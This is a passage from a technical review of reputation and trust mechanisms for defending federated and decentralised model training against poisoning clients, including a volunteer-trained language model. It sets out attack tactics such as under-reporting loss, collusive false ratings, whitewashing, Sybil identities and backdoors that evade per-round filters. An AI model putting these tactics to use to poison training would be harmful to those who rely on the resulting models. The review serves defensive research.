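| 0.20 | 5.1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 7.6 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 10.0 | 0 |

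At the strictest setting, half of the clients removed were honest. When the data were evenly distributed, every threshold from 0.10 to 0.35 removed all ten dishonest clients and no honest ones. A good threshold for one dataset may also fail on another. On unevenly distributed handwritten digits, a threshold of 0.10 already removed an average of 3.8 honest clients. Accuracy on the income data varied between 47% and 63% with no clear trend, so it gives little guidance on choosing a threshold.

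### Soft weights, probation and recovery

An alternative to excluding clients is to adjust their weights gradually. Younesi and colleagues do this with a reputation-weighted average. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, learn the weights along with the model. They point out that after a server removes suspicious clients, few of the remaining ones may hold examples of a particular class, and equal weights then neglect that class. Their server starts from the previous round's weights and moves them in the direction that lowers the weighted loss. It also caps each client's weight, which limits the damage even a fully trusted client can do.

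The method can exclude clients as well as weight them, because the server limits how many can have a weight above zero. It needs two exchanges with the clients per round and relies on losses that the clients report themselves. Other things being equal, a client that reports a lower loss gets more weight, so an attacker can under-report its loss to gain weight, up to the cap.

Probation delays any penalty until the server has seen several rounds. Patel, Chuprov and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Federated Learning Security with Trust Evaluation to Detect Adversarial Attacks*, trained a model to tell stop signs from other traffic signs. Twelve clients had about 120 images each, and two clients had swapped labels. In each round the server grouped the clients' models by similarity and measured how far each was from the centre of the largest group. It combined this distance with its earlier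 evaluations to get a trust value. The server took no action for three rounds, then removed the client with the lowest trust in round 4 and, from then on, any client with trust below 0.15.

The server removed the two bad clients, in rounds 4 and 6, and kept all the honest ones. Probation mattered because one honest client had a reputation of 0 after the first round, while the bad clients had almost 0.5. The honest client recovered within three rounds. But the rule for round 4 removes a client even if all of them are honest. The clients also had similar data, and Patel and colleagues report no run without exclusion, so the study does not show how much exclusion improved accuracy.

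During probation, attackers' updates count in full. Recovery rules also help attackers. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) raises or lowers reputation by a percentage after probation so that honest clients can regain their standing, but an attacker could regain it the same way. If the reward were 10% per good round, a client whose reputation had dropped to 0.1 would need 24 good rounds to get back to 0.9.

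Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026), in *PoCQ*, argue against permanently removing clients on statistical evidence, because doing so treats an inference as proof. In their system, which has no central server, clients check the size and direction of one another's updates. A client whose score falls below 0.1 is suspended for 5 rounds, and repeat suspensions last 10, 20 and then 40 rounds. After each suspension, the client returns with the starting score of 0.5. The system permanently expels a client only for violations that the public record proves, such as copying another client's update.

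One experiment compared PoCQ with two older systems on uneven medical image data, with 16 honest clients, 4 malicious clients and five attacks. Over the five runs, PoCQ suspended 4 of 80 honest clients, while the older systems excluded 25 and 42. But PoCQ detected only 8 of 20 attackers, compared with 12 for each of the older systems.

At PoCQ's settings, a client that fails every check reaches the threshold after three scored rounds. Including a five-round warm-up, it would take part in 15 of the first 50 rounds, although the filter would still check each of its updates. Suspension works much less well when a client is honest but has persistently unusual data. If the filter rejects 60% of its updates, its score falls below 0.1 after about nine rounds on average. By its fourth suspension, it would sit out 40 rounds after taking part in nine.

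### When trusted clients define what is normal

Unusual clients also face a problem when they are compared with an average that depends on reputation. AFA compares each client with an average weighted by score. Suppose six clients have common data and four have rare data, all in equal amounts. At first the rare group makes up 40% of the average. If the common group's scores become 0.9 and the rare group's become 0.5, the rare group's share drops to 27%. The average moves away from the rare group, so its updates look even more unusual. If AFA then blocks the group, the average includes only updates from clients with common data.

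Several designs define trust partly as agreement with the majority. Bouchiha and Blanc define it as agreement with the robust consensus. In *FedAgain* (2026), a system for recognising kidney stones, a client earns more trust if its data are representative of the whole population. This is sensible if unusual images are usually corrupted, but it penalises a hospital that specialises in rare cases.

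Attackers can look more normal than honest clients. Abed and colleagues tested an attack that starts from the average honest update and shifts it slightly, within the usual variation. They gave the attackers all the honest updates, which PoCQ would normally hide from them. The attackers' updates had an average cosine similarity of 0.692 to the reference direction, compared with 0.226 for honest updates, and PoCQ rejected none of the attackers' updates. A server that weighted clients by this similarity would give each attacker about three times as much influence as an honest client.

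Selection can create a similar loop. *VARS-FL* selects clients at random to begin with, then fills most places with the highest scorers and the rest at random. It scores a client by multiplying its average quality by $\log(1 + p)$, where $p$ is the number of rounds the client has joined. A client that has joined once therefore needs about 4.4 times the average quality of one that has joined 20 times to outrank it. The random places give such a client its main chance to catch up, but they give attackers the same chance. *Addressing Data Quality Decompensation in Federated Learning via Dynamic Client Selection* (2025) gives diminishing credit for reputations above the average, to stop the same few clients from dominating. It also penalises reputations below the average more heavily, and some clients will always be below average unless all scores are equal.

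A server can weaken the loop by filtering updates without reputation weights, then applying the weights only to the updates it accepts. Malkani recommends the same order for weights based on dataset size. When the median was weighted by dataset size, the skin-image centre with more than half the data determined the entire result. Likewise, any client with more than half of the total reputation would determine a median weighted by reputation.

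### Scoring clients under secure aggregation

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates that most reputation systems evaluate. *Fast, Private, and Protected* avoids the conflict by judging only the outcome of a whole round. Every client starts with a reputation of 1. In the main tests, with 12 clients, each round worked as follows:

1. The server draws nine clients, favouring those with high reputations, and they report the current model's loss on their own data.
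2. If the average loss is more than 1.25 times that of the last approved model, the server restores the approved model. It also multiplies the reputation of everyone who trained in the previous round by 0.85.
3. Otherwise it approves the current model and multiplies those reputations by 1.2, up to a maximum of 1.
4. The six clients that reported the highest losses train, and the server receives only their combined update.

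Suppose one attacker ruins every round it joins, and the server initially chooses the six clients at random. An honest client then shares 5/11, or 45%, of its rounds with the attacker. Since 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, one good round slightly more than offsets one bad round, and honest reputations tend to recover as long as fewer than about 53% of rounds are bad. The attacker has only bad rounds, so its reputation falls to $0.85^{18} \approx 0.05$ after 18 of them. The server then rarely selects it, so honest clients have fewer bad rounds.

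The measured reputations fit this calculation. The attacker's reputation stayed around 0.05, and honest clients stayed at 0.85 or above. The model was a small neural network trained on artificial data with six classes. When the attacker sent random noise or reversed its update, accuracy was close to 80%, about the same as without an attack, while plain averaging failed. The trimmed mean also came close to 80% under attack, although it had reached only about 60% without an attacker, for unexplained reasons. Bad rounds became rarer during training, which suggests that reputation reduced the number of wasted rounds. Restoring the model was not tested without reputation, so reputation's effect on final accuracy is unknown.

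With more attackers, the scores would separate much more slowly. If two of the 12 clients were attackers, 73% of an honest client's rounds would be bad at first, and honest reputations would fall too, though more slowly than the attackers'. Another test used 345 honest clients, seven of whom trained in each round. If 30% of the 345 had been attackers, about 92% of rounds would have been bad, and the server would have undone almost all of the training. With random selection, each client would have trained about once in 49 rounds, and the typical honest reputation would have taken more than 800 rounds to reach twice an attacker's.

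The scheme also relies on clients to report their losses honestly. One dishonest evaluator among nine could report 3.25 times the usual loss and so cancel a good round, lowering the reputation of everyone who trained in it. The loss would not reveal a backdoor either, a problem the paper leaves to future work.

Group results can be used to rank clients even without cancelling any rounds. In *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, Pejó, Tótth and Biczók (2020) gave every client in a round a point if the model improved more than in the previous round. Each client lost a point if the model got worse, and also lost a point if the next round brought a larger improvement. After 100 rounds, these scores ranked clients by the quality of their labels better than chance in all 12 settings, though less accurately when there were more clients.

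Pejó and colleagues regard this as a privacy leak, because the scores reveal something about each client's data that secure aggregation was meant to hide. The simplest protection is for every client to join every round, which makes it impossible to distinguish clients by group scores. That is a serious limitation for hospitals and banks, which could otherwise all take part every time.

Testing clients in overlapping groups is a compromise between identifying attackers and protecting privacy. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) uses secure aggregation separately within each group and tests each group's combined model. In its example with five clients, one group contains clients 1, 2 and 4, and the other contains 2, 3 and 5. If only the first group fails and the tests are accurate, client 2 is honest and the suspects are 1 and 4. Each client has the same privacy as in secure aggregation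 among three clients instead of five. Smaller groups identify attackers more precisely but reveal more about each client. If every group contains an attacker, every test fails and FedGT flags all the clients, including the honest ones.

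## Sharing scores between servers and peers, with and without a blockchain

A reputation score normally stays with the server that computed it. When a hospital joins a second project run by someone else, the new server doesn't have its record and must treat it as a newcomer. In decentralised training, clients send their models directly to one another and no server keeps a common record, so each client has a record only of how its own neighbours have behaved. Sharing scores would help in both cases, but a server or client can supply false ones.

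### False praise and false accusation

False praise is an undeserved high rating, and false accusation is a low rating for a client that does nothing wrong. Suppose five clients rate one another from 0 to 1, and each client's score is the average of the four ratings it receives. Honest raters give honest clients 0.9 and malicious ones 0.2. Colluders give each other 1 and everyone else 0.

The usual solution is to weight each rating by the rater's own score, recalculate all the scores, and repeat until they converge, much as EigenTrust does. The table shows the results with and without weighting.

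| Raters | Method | Honest client's score | Malicious client's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rate honestly | average | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Two of five collude | average | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Two of five collude | weighted | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Three of five collude | average | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Three of five collude | weighted | 0 | 1 |

Under a plain average, two colluders score almost as high as the honest clients. Weighting the ratings restores part of the honest clients' lead, because they start slightly ahead and each recalculation adds to that lead. With three colluders, weighting helps the attackers instead and leaves the honest clients with scores of zero. EigenTrust guards against this by reserving some of the weight for a few members whom the operator trusts in advance, so somebody still has to choose those members.

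Weighting also assumes that a client that trains well rates honestly. A drug company could send excellent updates and still falsely accuse a competitor. It would help to score each rater's reliability separately, as the collusion-resistant scheme discussed earlier does for its servers. But if the system measures reliability by agreement with other raters, it will also discount a client that is the only one to notice an attack.

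### What a blockchain can guarantee

Many proposals store shared scores on a blockchain, a record that many computers copy and extend under common rules. Each new block contains a hash, or short fingerprint, of the previous block, and this hash changes if anyone alters that block's contents. Computers called validators approve new blocks and can also run smart contracts, which are programs stored on the chain.

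Updates are usually too large to store this way. Clients keep them elsewhere, often on the file-sharing network IPFS, and record only their hashes. The chain holds these hashes along with the verdicts and scores. Whether this makes a reputation trustworthy depends on several separate claims:

| Claim | Does the blockchain guarantee it? |
|---|---|
| Nobody has altered an old verdict | Yes, if enough validators are honest |
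| The score follows from the recorded verdicts | Yes, if a smart contract computes it |
| A stored update is the one the client sent | Yes, but only while somebody keeps the file |
| The verdict was correct | No |
| Two accounts belong to different people | No |

The chain permanently stores whatever verdict an evaluator submits, even a false accusation. Zero-knowledge proofs can help with this problem by showing that somebody carried out a calculation correctly, without revealing the data behind it. *ZK-HybridFL* (2026) uses them to check clients' updates, and the chain can verify a proof in less than a second. But a correctly executed test can still miss an attack. Bouchiha and Blanc give the example of VerifBFL, which proves that a client's model reached a certain accuracy but remains vulnerable to a client that plants a backdoor through its own data. They also note that *SettleFL* (2026),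 a protocol for paying rewards on public chains, assumes that somebody has already evaluated the contributions correctly.

Anyone can open several accounts on a public chain, so separate accounts are not evidence of separate people. The three colluders in the example could be one person. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) checks each client's identity before admitting it. The protection then comes from whoever vouches for the identities, and a system with an ordinary database could use the same check.

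### The Zurich and armasuisse ledger

On a permissioned ledger, only known organisations act as validators. Kang's scheme kept its servers' opinions on one. Von der Assen, Hunkeler and colleagues (2024), in *Reputation System based on Distributed Ledger to Secure Decentralized Federated Learning*, extended the idea to training without a server. The team came from the University of Zurich, the University of Murcia and armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement office. In each round, every client does the following:

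1. It measures the cosine similarity between its own model and each model it receives, and cubes the result. A similarity of 0.9 becomes 0.73, and 0.5 becomes 0.13.
2. It writes these numbers to a smart contract as its opinions of the senders.
3. It reads back each sender's reputation, which is the average opinion among all the clients that exchanged models with that sender.
4. It averages the models, weighted by reputation.

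The contract also penalises outliers. When clients' reputations vary widely, it divides any reputation at least one standard deviation from the median by $(2n)^2$, where $n$ is the distance from the median in standard deviations. The divisor is 4 at one standard deviation and 16 at two.

Ten clients trained a small network on handwritten digits for ten rounds, with three validators. The attackers added large random noise to their models. Accuracy stayed high as the attackers' share rose to 50%. Krum was almost as robust, but plain averaging failed.

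The result at 50% is hard to reconcile with the published contract. In a test with four attackers, the attackers rated one another higher than honest clients rated one another, and each group gave the other low ratings. If five attackers and five honest clients did the same, each client would receive four ratings from its own group and five from the other, and the attackers would have the higher averages. Von der Assen and colleagues attribute the robustness to the two groups separating and mostly ignoring each other. But that requires each client to give more weight to its own group's opinions, whereas the contract averages everyone's. The attackers' models also resembled one another, which is odd because independent noise of that size should make them almost unrelated. A shared random seed would explain the resemblance.

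The team also tested false ratings, which few studies do. Some clients submitted random ratings from round five, and their own reputations fell to zero. The published rule does not explain this either, since it penalises clients for receiving unusual ratings, not for giving them. Random ratings are also a milder attack than collusion, in which clients agree on whom to praise and whom to accuse.

The evidence on computation and delay is clearer. Training took at least 97% of the processing time, so the ledger added little computation. The delay depends on how often the ledger creates a block. With immediate blocks, combining the models took 0.47 seconds, compared with 0.33 for Krum and 0.03 for plain averaging. With a block every 12 seconds, as on the public blockchain Ethereum, it took 9.08 seconds. That delay would matter little if each round of training lasted twenty minutes.

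At Ethereum's prices in April 2024, the ten rounds would have cost $13 with three clients and $79 with ten. Every client rates every other, so the number of opinions grows roughly with the square of the number of clients. If the cost grows at the same rate, ten rounds with 100 clients would cost about $7,800. A private ledger avoids these fees, but its users must trust the validators, and with only three validators, any two could work together to rewrite the record.

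### AutoDFL and cheaper public chains

AutoDFL is designed to make public chains affordable. Bouchiha and Blanc, whose own system follows the same design, describe the workflow:

1. Someone who wants a model publishes the task and the test data, and locks the reward in a smart contract.
2. Clients apply, and the system selects among them by reputation. It may also ask for a deposit.
3. The selected clients train, store their updates on IPFS and record the hashes on the chain.
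4. A network of evaluators, called oracles, fetches the updates, filters them and combines the accepted ones.
5. The new model goes to IPFS and its hash to the chain, and the next round begins.
6. When the task ends, the evaluators update the clients' reputations on the chain.

A zk-rollup reduces the computation done on the main blockchain. An operator processes many transactions off the main chain, then submits one zero-knowledge proof that the resulting payments and scores follow from the rules. The main chain checks only the proof. *AutoDFL* (Dif, Bouchiha and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of more than 3,000 transactions per second and up to 20 times less gas, Ethereum's unit for measuring and charging for computation. At that speed, 10,000 clients could record one hash each in about three seconds.

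Recording only hashes also keeps costs down. The system in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* used 47.4 million gas for ten clients over 100 rounds, regardless of model size. The paper estimates the cost on Arbitrum, another rollup that settles on Ethereum, at about $0.14, excluding Ethereum's data fees, but that figure fits a single round. At the paper's assumed gas price and an ether price of $3,000, all 100 rounds would cost about $14. On Arbitrum's test network, half of the transactions were confirmed within 1.2 seconds. *AuditFL* (2026), a payment and record-keeping layer for open projects, found that most of the cost comes from each client's separate transactions, which batching reduces.

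The rollup makes transactions cheaper but does not make the oracles' evaluations more reliable, because its proof covers only the bookkeeping. Bouchiha and Blanc assume that the oracle network is secure and leave collusion among evaluators outside their threat model. They also criticise AutoDFL because an attacker that its tests do not detect can build up a high reputation. A project that moves from a single server to AutoDFL has to trust the oracles and their test data instead of the server.

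### RepuNet: sharing scores without a ledger

Marroqui Penalva, Martínez Beltrán and colleagues (2025), in *RepuNet*, leave out the blockchain. Each client keeps its own scores for its neighbours, based on four measurements between 0 and 1:

- how similar the neighbour's model is to its own;
- whether an unusual share of the model's parameters has changed;
- how promptly the model arrives;
- whether the neighbour is sending too many messages.

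Each round, the client reweights the four measurements, giving more weight to those that have moved further from that neighbour's past average. It blends the resulting score with the neighbour's earlier scores and with the average rating from other clients. If a neighbour scores below 0.6, the client discards its model for that round but keeps rating it so that its score can recover.

One recorded case shows why the changing weights matter. An attacker began sending altered models in round 7. In round 8 its four measurements were 0.36, 0.29, 0.94 and 0.87. The last two were high because it still sent its models on time and did not flood the network. With equal weights it would have scored 0.615, just above the threshold. RepuNet gave the first two measurements 82% of the weight, which brings the score down to 0.43.

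The main tests used ten clients and handwritten digits. The table gives F1 scores for the trained model, where 1 is perfect classification.

| Attack | With RepuNet (round 8) | Without RepuNet (round 11) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% attackers, every client connected | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 30% attackers, random connections | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| 60% attackers, every client connected | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 30% attackers, attacking every second round | 0.68 | 0.68 |

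These differences probably overstate RepuNet's benefit. The attacks in the table started in round 7, so the models without RepuNet had been under attack for several more rounds when their scores were taken. The paper's abstract also claims F1 scores above 95% on handwritten digits, but no score in its comparison exceeds 0.69. In the last row, the model did just as well without RepuNet, so the attack did no visible damage for RepuNet to prevent.

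RepuNet more clearly detected clients that flooded the network. When flooding began in round 7, the attackers' reputations fell from about 0.98 to between 0.38 and 0.48, while those of honest clients stayed around 0.80. The system also added little overhead, lengthening training from 5 to 5.7 minutes when there was no attack.

The main weakness is that clients can submit false ratings. Marroqui Penalva and colleagues argue that the ratings are trustworthy because only clients running the reputation software can submit them, but a malicious client can run the software and still send false numbers. Suppose a client gives an attacker 0.43 and weights its own score and its neighbours' average equally. In a network of ten, eight other clients rate the attacker. If five of them collude and give it 1, and the other three give it 0.43, the attacker's score rises to 0.61 and the client accepts its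 model. The tests included networks with six attackers among ten clients, enough for this attack, but those attackers did not lie about one another. Storing the ratings on a blockchain would have preserved the false ones, since a blockchain does not correct what it records.

### Gauntlet: paying strangers to train a language model

The most realistic trial of an open reputation system comes from Templar AI (later Covenant AI), which trained language models with paid volunteers on Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards participants in its own cryptocurrency. Anyone could join the training without approval. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2025) describes Gauntlet, the mechanism the company used to score participants.

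The training data were public web pages. This isn't federated learning in the strict sense, since there was no private data to protect, but it allowed a validator to tell each client which data to use and then check the result. Here, a validator is a participant that scores the clients. Each round works as follows:

1. Each client trains on data that the validator assigns to it, and on any other data it likes, then uploads its update before a deadline.
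2. The validator picks a few clients at random, five in the first run. It applies each update separately to the model and measures how much the model's error falls on random data.
3. It ranks these clients and adjusts their ratings with OpenSkill, a system for rating players of multiplayer games.
4. It checks whether each update reduced the error more on the client's assigned data than on random data. A moving average $\mu$ of the answers, +1 for yes and −1 for no, shows whether the client has been doing its assigned work.
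5. It runs quick checks on a larger group. If a client's update is late or malformed, or its model is out of step with the validator's, the validator multiplies the client's $\mu$ by 0.75.
6. It multiplies each client's rating by $\mu$ to get its score. The 15 clients with the highest scores count equally in the next update of the model, and the others do not count at all.

The assigned data defend against copying. A client that resubmits someone else's update has not trained on its own assigned data, so its $\mu$ should stay near zero.

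A client's pay is proportional to the square of the difference between its score and the lowest score. The squaring is meant to discourage people from splitting their hardware among several accounts. If everyone else's scores stay the same, two equal accounts together earn more than a single account only if each keeps over 71% of the single account's lead over the lowest score.

However, the published rules seem to allow a way around this. An owner with two accounts could train once on the data assigned to both, then submit slightly altered versions of the result from each account. Each copy should pass the test in step 4 and earn a full score, so the owner would be paid twice for the same work.

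### What the rating added

Gauntlet needs to keep a record of past tests because a single test is a poor measure of a client. Lidin and colleagues found that the measured improvement varied greatly between rounds even when a client's behavior didn't change, though the ranking of clients within a round was more consistent. With 25 clients and five tests a round, each client would be tested only about once every five rounds. In a simulation, the rating soon distinguished between an ordinary client, one that used twice the normal amount of data, and one whose model was three steps out of date.

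This is good evidence that a record helps to measure contribution when tests are noisy and infrequent. The simulation contained no attackers, so it does not show whether a record protects against them. The paper also reports no full training run without the ratings.

The first model had 1.2 billion parameters and trained for 20,000 rounds. On three standard benchmarks, it scored within half a point of a centrally trained model with the same number of steps. The comparison is loose because the amount of data the volunteers used is only an estimate, 100 to 200 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The central model used 120 billion.

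*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a later and much larger run, which trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on nearly twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, it scored 80.6%, compared with 84.3% for LLaMA-2-70B.

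Anyone could join, but participants were expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, which keeps most people out. On average, 24.4 clients were active per round and the validator used 16.9 of their updates, below its limit of 20. Some updates failed its checks or seemed low-quality or copied, but the paper does not report how many were malicious. At least 70 different IDs contributed over the whole run. IDs on Bittensor can change owners, so the number of people may have been higher. A buyer could also inherit an ID's good rating unless the validator resets it.

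### What went wrong

An early version of Gauntlet let clients' models drift apart, so the validator could not determine whether an update scored badly because it was poor or because the client had started from a different model. Later versions kept all the models synchronised.

A more serious weakness is that a rating falls only after the validator has seen bad behaviour, and one enormous update could wreck the model before then. To prevent this, the first run scaled every client's contribution to the same length before combining them, and the second scaled them relative to the median length. These limits, applied in each round, protected the model from a single large update; reputation did not. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that malicious behaviour could also go undetected, and a backdoor is an obvious possibility.

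The 72-billion-parameter run attracted fewer clients than planned, so the developers had to lengthen the training schedule to reach their target amount of data.

Control was also less decentralised than the open entry suggests. Bittensor combines payment scores from several validators, but in the first system the validator with the most cryptocurrency at stake chose which clients' updates counted and supplied the official copy of the model. It therefore acted much like a central server for training.

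In April 2026, Covenant AI left Bittensor. *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), an article on the cryptocurrency news site The Block, reports that the company accused Jacob Steeves, the network's co-founder and a co-author of the first Gauntlet paper, of keeping control over the network. A second article, *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*, lists allegations that include suspending payments to Covenant's projects and using token sales to pressure the company. Steeves denied being able to suspend the payments. The dispute was about control of the network's money, which a public record of clients' scores does not settle.

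## Whitewashing: clients that return under a new identity

A reputation score belongs to an account. In an open project, a client with a bad score can abandon its account and open another, a tactic known as whitewashing. The possibility limits what any penalty can achieve:

1. A client can always exchange its score for the one that the server gives newcomers.
2. No penalty can therefore hold a client below the newcomer score for longer than rejoining takes.
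3. Deterrence therefore depends on the newcomer score and the cost of entry, not on how harshly the server punishes bad rounds.

A client can swap its score for a newcomer's only if enrolment is open. An excluded client can rejoin under a new identity on a public blockchain, but not in a consortium of named hospitals.

If clients can rejoin under a new identity, no penalty, including a permanent ban, can effectively last longer than it takes to open a new account. For example, if opening an account took eight rounds, a client in PoCQ would serve its first suspension, which lasts five rounds, but open a new account to avoid the longer ones.

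Even when clients can return under a new identity, penalties still work on those whose scores are above the newcomer score. If newcomers start at 0.5 and a client with a score of 0.9 begins sending updates that the filter always rejects, its score takes 12 rounds to fall to 0.5 under a moving average with a weight of 0.95 on the past. With a weight of 0.8, it takes three. The harsher rule gives the client less time to exploit its high score, but neither rule can keep it below 0.5, because it can rejoin as a newcomer. The time needed to rebuild a score also deters whitewashing by clients that want a high score, though not by those that never had one. With the weight of 0.95, a new account needs 32 accepted updates in a row to reach 0.9.

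Strict recovery rules can encourage whitewashing. In *RECESS Vaccine for Federated Learning* (2023), all clients start with the same score and lose a fixed amount each time the server flags them. The server permanently excludes a client whose score reaches zero, and raises scores only after a run of good rounds, such as ten. This is meant to make attackers stop poisoning or reduce it to a negligible level. But an attacker who opened a new account would regain the full starting score in less time than ten honest rounds take.

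Whitewashing removes only the protection that the record added, since a per-round filter ignores names.

### What each newcomer score costs

The table shows a client's expected average score over its first 50 rounds if the filter accepts 80% of updates from ordinary honest clients, 40% from honest clients with rare data and 10% from attackers. Scores are calculated using the moving average with a weight of 0.95 on the previous score.

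| Newcomer score | Ordinary honest client | Honest client with rare data | Attacker that keeps its name | Attacker with a new name every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0 |

Giving newcomers a score of 1 does not penalize honest newcomers, but it makes the record useless against whitewashing. *Fast, Private, and Protected* uses this starting score, so returning under a new name would have raised the attacker's score from about 0.05 back to 1. The attacker would then have ranked above honest clients that had lost reputation by sharing rounds with it.

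New clients usually start with a score of 0.5 as a compromise. In simulations by Bouchiha and Blanc, honest clients ended near 0.8 and malicious ones near 0.08 when the filter was good, so a malicious client that rejoined at 0.5 would raise its score about sixfold. Bouchiha and Blanc also keep a long-term score, in which the weight of earlier tasks starts at zero and grows with the number of tasks completed. This helps honest newcomers and whitewashers equally to establish themselves quickly.

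An attacker that keeps changing its identity has a score of 0.5, which gives it more influence than an honest client with rare data, whose score would settle at 0.4. The honest client would therefore also gain by whitewashing.

*Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility* (Domingo-Ferrer, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, 2021) starts clients at a score of 0 and resets any negative score to 0 at the end of each round. A client therefore cannot improve its score by returning under a new identity, which removes the incentive to do so. However, this puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. In the experiments, each good update earns its sender 0.005, and the server randomly discards some updates from clients with scores below 0.5. A newcomer would need at least 100 good updates to avoid these random discards, unless it also earned credit for passing on other clients' updates.

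The rules are even harder on a client that joins late. To protect privacy, clients send their updates to the server through one another, and a client refuses updates from anyone whose score is more than 0.03 below its own (or below 0.5, if its own score is above 0.5). A newcomer to an established network starts at 0, so it could use only intermediaries with scores of 0.03 or less, most of which would probably have earned those scores by misbehaving. The server would discard about half of what they submitted. The experiments did not reveal this problem because all 100 clients started at 0 together.

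A low starting score does the most harm when a newcomer brings a new kind of data. Suppose a children's hospital joins a project that has trained only on data from adults. Its updates look unusual because the model has not learned from children, and the model cannot learn much from them while the updates have little weight. The server could judge a newcomer's updates for several rounds before adding them to the model. This would keep an attacker out during the trial, but the hospital's updates would look just as unusual.

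### Why newcomers have to pay

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, showed that some disadvantage to newcomers is unavoidable when names are free. In their game, many players meet in random pairs each round, after which a share $\alpha$ leaves and the same number of newcomers arrives. Each player in a pair gains 1 if both cooperate and nothing if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the other loses 1. Players can see the full history of a name, but not who is behind it.

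If names are permanent, players can cooperate with newcomers and cheat only those who cheated in the previous round. This deters cheating because a cheater loses more in the next round than it gained. But if players can change names freely, a cheater can avoid the punishment by returning as a newcomer. Players could instead agree to stop cooperating permanently as soon as anyone cheats, but then a single mistake or malicious player would end all cooperation.

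The solution is for newcomers to pay dues. Established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who cooperate anyway. To see how often this must happen, take a large population that makes very few mistakes. Cheating an established player gains 1. The cheat remains in the game with probability $1-\alpha$ and comes back under a new name. It then meets an established player with probability $1-\alpha$ and loses 2 if that player collects dues. With probability $\alpha$ it meets a newcomer and misses the chance to collect dues itself, which costs 1. If established players collect dues with probability $q$, cheating does not pay when

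$$q\,(1-\alpha)(2-\alpha) \ge 1$$

If a tenth of the players leave each round, $q$ must be at least 0.58. Every act of cheating lowers the combined gain of the pair from 2 to 1, so the dues reduce the average gain per round from 1 to

$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}$$

or about 0.95 in this example. The loss comes to about half a unit over each player's lifetime.

Friedman and Resnick proved that no other equilibrium does noticeably better if the population is large, mistakes are rare but do happen, and $\alpha$ is below 0.3. Established players must do sufficiently better than newcomers, or they would cheat and start again. The least wasteful way to create that difference is to transfer value from newcomers to established players. In a large population somebody makes a mistake almost every round, so charging dues only after a round in which somebody cheated would make little difference, though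 it may seem fairer.

A low reputation weight is a wasteful way to impose dues on newcomers, because the model loses their data and nobody receives a matching benefit. A project could instead use newcomers' updates at full weight once they pass the filter, but withhold payment or the finished model for some time. This would deter free-riders, who want the reward, but not saboteurs. Friedman and Resnick's result offers little help against saboteurs, since their equilibrium tolerates a few malicious players but does not change how those players behave.

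### Many identities at once

A whitewasher uses one account after another. An attacker with Sybil identities uses many at the same time. If $k$ newcomers each have a score of $s$, and the honest clients' scores add up to $W$, the attacker's share of the total weight is

$$\frac{ks}{ks + W}$$

for datasets of equal size. Twenty honest clients with scores of 0.9 have a total weight of 18. An attacker needs 36 accounts to match them if newcomers start at 0.5, and 360 if they start at 0.05. Lowering the newcomer score multiplies the number of accounts needed, but this only helps if accounts are limited or cost something.

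Accounts can be very cheap. In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) assumed that an attacker can buy control of a hijacked device for $1, but that only one device in 100 runs the target application and holds real data. They attacked a model that about 1,000 clients trained on small photographs. The coordinate-wise median served as the filter, and malicious clients made up 20% of the total.

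| Attack | Assumed cost | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 251 fake clients | $251 | 32.8% |
| 1 compromised and 249 fake clients | $250 | 13.3% |
| 200 compromised clients | $20,000 | 10.6% |

In the mixed attack, the attacker trained an image generator on the compromised client's photographs and used its output to compute more convincing malicious updates. This did nearly as much damage as compromising 200 real clients, at about 1% of the cost. The study did not include reputation scores, but it shows that Sybil identities also threaten per-round filters such as the median, which counts every client equally, however new its account.

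A few fake identities can be enough to poison a model trained with plain averaging. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024), a survey, cites an experiment in which two Sybil identities made a model classify handwritten 1s as 7s. FoolsGold, the defence from *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018), compares clients' update histories for similarity. It does not stop a client that poisons the model alone, and it loses those histories whenever clients change their names.

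### Why a server cannot simply count machines

Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, examined whether computers can establish that they are distinct without a central authority to identify them. In the model, a computer knows others only through messages on a shared network, and nobody can break standard cryptography. The only direct test is then to set each identity a task that one machine could not do for several identities, such as solving a puzzle within a time limit. Douceur proved four limits:

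- An attacker with $\rho$ times the resources of the weakest participant can pass as $\rho$ participants.
- If the tests do not happen simultaneously, one attacker can create any number of identities by passing them one at a time.
- If $q$ existing members can vouch for a new one, $q$ attackers can admit any number of fakes.
- If members test applicants at different times, even one weak attacker can obtain as many identities as there are honest members, divided by $q$.

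Douceur concluded that preventing Sybil attacks requires participants to have nearly equal resources, the whole system to be tested simultaneously, and each new identity to be vouched for by more participants than there are attackers, which is unrealistic in a large open network. A federated learning system therefore cannot rely on a test that a phone must be able to pass, because a data centre could pass it thousands of times. The result does not rule out making new identities hard to obtain in other ways.

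To solve the problem of whitewashing, even a central federated learning server must know who is behind each account or trust somebody who does. It cannot rely on training to tell clients apart, since one training run can supply several accounts, as in Gauntlet.

### Experiments rarely let attackers rejoin

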